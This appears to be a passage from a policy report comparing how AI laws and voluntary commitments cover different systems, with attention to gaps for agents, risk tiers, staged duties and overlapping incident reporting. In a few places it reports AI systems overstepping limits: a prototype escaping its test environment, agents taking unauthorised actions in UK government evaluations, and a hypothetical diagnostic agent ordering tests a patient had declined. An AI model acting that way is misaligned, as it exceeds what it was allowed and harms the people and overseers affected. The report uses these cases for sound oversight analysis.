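| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Covered |
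| White House commitments of 2023 (voluntary) | Not covered | Disputed | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| White House Accord of 2026 (voluntary) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Company capability thresholds (voluntary) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

### Gaps in each kind of scope

China's Measures cover the four systems that the public can use, but not the other two. They regulate the human-level system mainly as a source of content. Its developer would have to label its images and keep it from producing content that incites subversion, but nobody would have to check whether it could do the work of an AI laboratory.

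The five measures with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations do much better before release, but all of them miss the image generator, the assembled agent and the human-level system. Leaving out the image generator is reasonable, because other laws can deal with it. An older California law, described in CalMatters's digest of SB 53, requires anyone who offers generative AI to Californians to publish documentation about its training data. That law applies from release and has no compute threshold, so it would cover the startup, but it would do little about the abuse.

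Missing the human-level system is a much worse failure. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is partly meant to help Congress judge whether superintelligence is likely, but it would not cover the system most relevant to that question. Such a system is less far-fetched than it was in 2023, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.

The Sanders and Casar bill covers four of the six systems, mostly because of its list of precursor traits. Without that list, the ban would probably not apply to the chatbot, the staff-only model or the prototype, and only the temporary pause on large training runs would affect their developer. The ban might not cover the human-level system either, because it matches people without exceeding them.

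The EU AI Act is the only regime with no case marked "not covered". It deals with the image generator by banning a kind of product, the chatbot mainly through rules for models, and the human-level system through a capability standard that doesn't depend on compute. Coverage is disputed where it is unclear whether anything has reached the market or who counts as the maker.

### Gaps that remain when regimes are combined

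A company that operates everywhere has to obey all the binding laws, which closes some of the gaps. California law covers the staff-only model even if EU law does not, and EU and Chinese law cover the human-level system that California law leaves out.

No binding law in the table clearly covers the escaped prototype. The large developer has promised to prevent such break-ins, but only in voluntary agreements and its own policies. California could perhaps fine the developer if it had made a promise about test security in its published framework and broken it. A duty on developers alone would also not cover tests that other organisations run. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published its own account of agents taking unauthorised actions during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

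Adding up the regimes also overstates coverage, because each law protects people in a particular place. China's rules for public-facing AI services, for example, don't protect someone in Texas whose AI assistant buys the wrong thing.

### Six regimes scored by layer

A rule can also cover every part of an AI agent and still not address what the parts do together. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) tried to measure this problem in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They scored six regimes on each of eight layers of an AI system: source data, document retrieval, the model, its output, its memory, the agent, its actions and feedback.

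| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing in the regime applies to the layer |
| 1 | Only indirect provisions or voluntary guidance apply |
| 2 | A general duty applies |
| 3 | A specific, enforceable duty targets the layer |

The regimes were the EU AI Act, India's data protection law, China's rules, US federal and state law, and two voluntary standards: the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST and the international AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The first four layers scored 1.9 on average and the last four scored 1.0. Source data and the model each averaged 2.3, while actions averaged 0.8 and the agent layer 0.3.

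Of the six regimes, the four with binding law all scored zero at the agent layer. The two voluntary standards each scored 1 because NIST's framework mentions agents and the ISO standard lists autonomy as a risk factor. None of the six specifies how one AI system may delegate authority to another.

The book's example is an imaginary diagnostic system in an Indian health centre. The system can order follow-up tests without asking a person, and it books one even after retrieving a note that the patient has declined further testing. It could comply with India's rules on medical devices and data, and with the EU AI Act if it were sold in the EU, but none of these rules would prevent the mistake or even ensure a record of it.

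The writers say the scores are their own reading of the law, and some are hard to defend. NIST's framework is voluntary, so under their scale it should never score above 1, yet it gets a 3 for both the model and its output. Capping both voluntary standards at 1 would lower the averages to about 1.5 for the first four layers and 0.9 for the last four, which would narrow the gap but not close it. China's zero also looks out of date. It is based on a 2025 framework that names agents as a risk, but Chinese agencies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, which should raise the score to 1. Three regimes would then remain at zero, and still no regime would have a binding rule written for agents.

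The claim that nobody counts as the provider of an assembled agent under the EU AI Act is also debatable. It is fairly convincing for a hospital that connects several companies' models for its own use, but a business that sells the finished agent under its own name looks much more like an ordinary provider. Even then, a shopping assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the business would have few duties beyond telling customers they are dealing with AI.

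Governments have only begun to write guidance for AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles, identifies only one formal framework dedicated to agents, which Singapore released in January 2026.

### How common rules for general-purpose AI are

The EU is unusual in having binding duties for general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil, for rules relevant to such models. As of 30 July 2026 they had found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and ten of the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

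The definitions show that lawmakers have focused on generative AI. Of the 52 definitions in the survey, 27 define "generative AI" and only eight define "general-purpose AI". More than two-thirds do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define the class of AI.

Only the EU and South Korea base any duty on a property of the model. Elsewhere, duties depend on who uses the AI or for what purpose. Likewise, more prohibitions target a use (90) than a capability (24) or an outcome (13). Six of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in EU law and one in Korean law. Only the EU provision is counted in the survey's abstract.

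These figures describe the law as written, in a sample that the researchers chose rather than drew at random. The researchers left out the United States, China and anything to do with defence. They also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, a choice that favours the EU. Formal status can also be misleading. Japan has no binding provisions in the survey, but an expert there told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

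The other jurisdictions may be right to focus on use, since those rules are the easiest for them to enforce. But this leaves very few governments to deal with the staff-only model and the escaped prototype. If California and the EU get those cases wrong, Japan or Brazil is unlikely to make up for it.

### Layers and stages compared

Layered rules apply different duties at the same time, to different companies or to different levels of risk. Staged rules add duties as a system develops, as its abilities grow or as set dates pass. Many regimes combine the two.

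| Design | What starts the next duty | Who decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers for the model, the product and its use | Someone sells the model, builds it into a product or applies it to a task | Each company works out its own role, and a regulator can disagree | The harm comes from a combination that no single company controls |
| Layers by risk tier | A model crosses a threshold, or its use appears on a list | Lawmakers write the tiers, and regulators may be able to move a model between them | A dangerous system lands in a low tier |
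| Stages of development | Training, staff use or release begins | Mostly the developer | Staff use begins gradually, or release never comes |
| Stages of capability | A test result or a forecast reaches a threshold | Mostly the developer, sometimes with an outside evaluator | The test understates what the model can do |
| Stages by date | The date arrives | Lawmakers | Standards are late, or AI changes before the duty begins |

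#### Layers for models, products and uses

The advantage of dividing duties this way is that each company is responsible for what it controls. A law needs more than a model layer, as the image generator shows. Its model was trained with 10²² operations, too few to meet the European Commission's test for general-purpose models, so only the EU's rules on products and uses apply to it. For malware, though, the model layer matters most.

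Information also has to pass between the layers. The business behind the assembled agent cannot judge the risks of three models it did not train, and none of the three developers knows what the others' models will do. The EU AI Act entitles the business to documentation about each model, but this documentation does not cover how the models behave together. A practical fix would be to make whoever gives an agent its permissions responsible for testing the combination.

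#### Risk tiers

How a law combines its criteria matters as much as the criteria themselves. A model can enter the EU's top tier through its training compute, through capabilities that match those of the best models, or through designation by the Commission. Schwab and colleagues explain that under South Korea's decree a model must meet all three conditions: more than 10²⁶ training operations, state-of-the-art technology and a sufficiently severe risk. The human-level system would enter the EU's top tier but could not enter South Korea's, however dangerous it was.

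The EU's approach is safer but less selective. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use a compute threshold must either handle many more models or keep raising the threshold. Requiring a model to meet every condition, as South Korea does, keeps the regulator's workload small, but one outdated number can stop the whole tier from applying. It seems better to cover any model that meets at least one condition.

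#### Stages of development

SB 1047 had the fullest set of stages, with duties before training, before use and after release. OpenAI now holds its own reviews at similar points. Both schemes can take effect before a test detects a dangerous ability.

Some stages should apply even if a model is never launched, though. The EU Code of Practice requires a full risk report by launch, so a model that stays in-house never reaches the deadline. A time limit would solve this, for example by requiring the report at release or 60 days after staff begin using the model, whichever comes first.

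#### Stages of capability

Capability thresholds are the most logical way to stage duties, since a model's abilities make it dangerous, but the result depends on how testers measure those abilities. Testers normally limit how much computing an agent may use before it has to stop, and a single score doesn't show the effect of that choice. *More compute, more capability*, from UK AISI, the government institute that recorded the nineteen unauthorised actions, found that raising the limit changed how capable the agents appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and even how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

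With the earlier threshold of 10 break-ins on 20 simulated networks, a model might succeed on 8 under the standard computing limit and 13 with ten times as much computing, which would put it below the threshold in one test and above it in the other. A wealthy attacker would use more than the standard limit. A rule based on capability therefore needs to set how much computing the tester must allow, and to raise that amount as computing gets cheaper.

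The next stage could also depend on progress in safety. Kaplan explains that under common limits proposed by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, each laboratory would promise not to cross the next limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. Ordinary capability thresholds let a company continue once it has added the required safeguards. Pachocki's version is stricter because it could stop the company for as long as the research took. That would give the company a strong reason to declare the milestone met, so an outside body would need to decide whether it had been.

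#### Stages by date

Dates are easy to understand, need no test, and give companies time to prepare and regulators time to hire staff. But they aren't tied to what AI can do when the rules take effect. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses, the models those uses depend on kept improving. Dates suit duties that require preparation, such as building an audit system, but are a poor way to decide when a dangerous model needs safeguards.

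### Ways to revise a rule's scope

All these designs depend on thresholds, lists or definitions that will become outdated. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (Reuel and Undheim, 2024) points out that the EU could add rules for foundation models only because it was still negotiating the AI Act when those models took off. Had they taken off after the law was finished, the Act might have been largely ineffective for them. Lawmakers can't count on such timing, so several regimes include ways to change their scope.

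#### Delegated powers

A legislature can let a regulator change some details of a law without a new vote. The EU AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold, and South Korea's AI law leaves its threshold to a presidential decree. Delegation is probably the best way to handle numbers, which go out of date fastest.

Lawmakers are often reluctant to delegate rulemaking power. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), amendments replaced that power with annual recommendations from the Department of Technology, which the legislature can ignore. Of the 101 instruments that Schwab and colleagues studied across twenty jurisdictions, only six were binding regulations made under a parent law, and only one of those, South Korea's decree, was made under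 a general AI law.

Delegation might let officials extend a law to companies the legislature never meant to cover. A law can limit this risk by delegating only the threshold and leaving the duties and penalties to the legislature or, as in the EU, by letting lawmakers block a change.

#### Scheduled reviews

A review requirement obliges someone to check a rule regularly but does not guarantee any change. SB 53 requires reviews of both companies' safety frameworks and the law's own definitions. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year (DLA Piper, 2025). If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't define that phrase, so a company could weaken a safeguard and decide that the change was too small to explain.

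A yearly review is also slow for a compute threshold because training methods improve quickly. Reviews would work better if an event, such as a capable model appearing below the threshold, could trigger them early.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, for example, would end its testing programme after seven years. Expiry dates address the fear that emergency powers will become permanent, and they make supporters show that a rule has been useful. But a deadlocked legislature can let a good rule lapse, and seven years is a very long time in AI. Calling a rule temporary does not guarantee that it will end. China's *Interim* Measures are still in force more than three years after they took effect.

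Expiry dates suit bans and pauses better than they suit reporting duties. A pause is costly and rests on a judgement about current dangers, so lawmakers should have to make it again. A duty to report escapes costs little to meet and becomes more useful as the records build up.

#### Principles that become rules

A law can also begin with a broad principle and leave the details for later, as Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a set procedure. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new systems but are harder and more expensive to enforce.

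The proposal has three parts that need to happen together. Lawmakers would require developers to follow the principles, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how they did so, and governments would urgently build expertise. As good practice became clearer, the principles would become specific rules. A few requirements could be specific from the start, and isolating hacking tests from the internet looks like a good candidate because the incidents of 2026 have already shown what goes wrong.

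Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind this advice, including that the risks are changing quickly and poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. They accept that more specific rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

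The assumption about regulators is the most doubtful. An office with a few dozen staff may find it no easier to judge a company's account of its own safety than to write a rule. California has adopted something like the principle by letting companies describe their own approach, but with much less of the close oversight. If regulators never develop the expertise, the company's description effectively remains the rule.

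Reuel and Undheim also favour binding minimum standards that governments keep revising as they learn what works, with more groups taking part. They warn that this can lead to shallow oversight, uncertainty and capture, in which the industry gains control of its regulator. Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby, so it would help to publish the evidence for each change.

### The costs of layering

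The most obvious drawback is overlap. Suppose thieves steal the chatbot's weights and someone dies as a result. The developer would have 15 days to tell California and, from January, 72 hours to tell New York. It would also have to tell the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", though Schwab and colleagues note that the law sets no fixed period. Each office has its own definition of an incident, so lawyers would have to compare definitions while engineers tried to contain the damage. A shared form and a single deadline would remove much of this burden without weakening any duty.

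Uncertainty is harder to fix. Under a single rule, a company only has to work out whether it is covered, but under layered rules, the small business behind the assembled agent must work out whether it is a provider or a user, whether it has changed any of the models enough to become responsible for them, and which regulator to ask. Large developers have lawyers for this, so the burden falls most heavily on small firms, and the firms that combine other companies' models are often small. Officials can reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples, as the Commission has done for general-purpose models.

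Layered rules also need regulators who can enforce them. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. Only four of the 31 bodies designed specifically for AI had enforcement powers, and one of those four existed only in a Kenyan bill. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. A British or Japanese tester that discovers a dangerous ability can publish a report but cannot order the developer to do anything.

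Older regulators have the advantage of existing power over the companies they supervise. A bank will usually follow its supervisor's guidance on AI, even if the guidance isn't law, because it needs to keep its licence. But these regulators' rules still have their original triggers, so a bank may not have to report a model failure that doesn't cause a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction.

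Even if every layer works, nobody may see the whole problem. In all twenty jurisdictions, companies and public bodies have to report only on what they control. If the same flaw appeared in three developers' models and in a dozen agents built on them, each report might look minor, and no jurisdiction in the survey has a body responsible for combining such reports.
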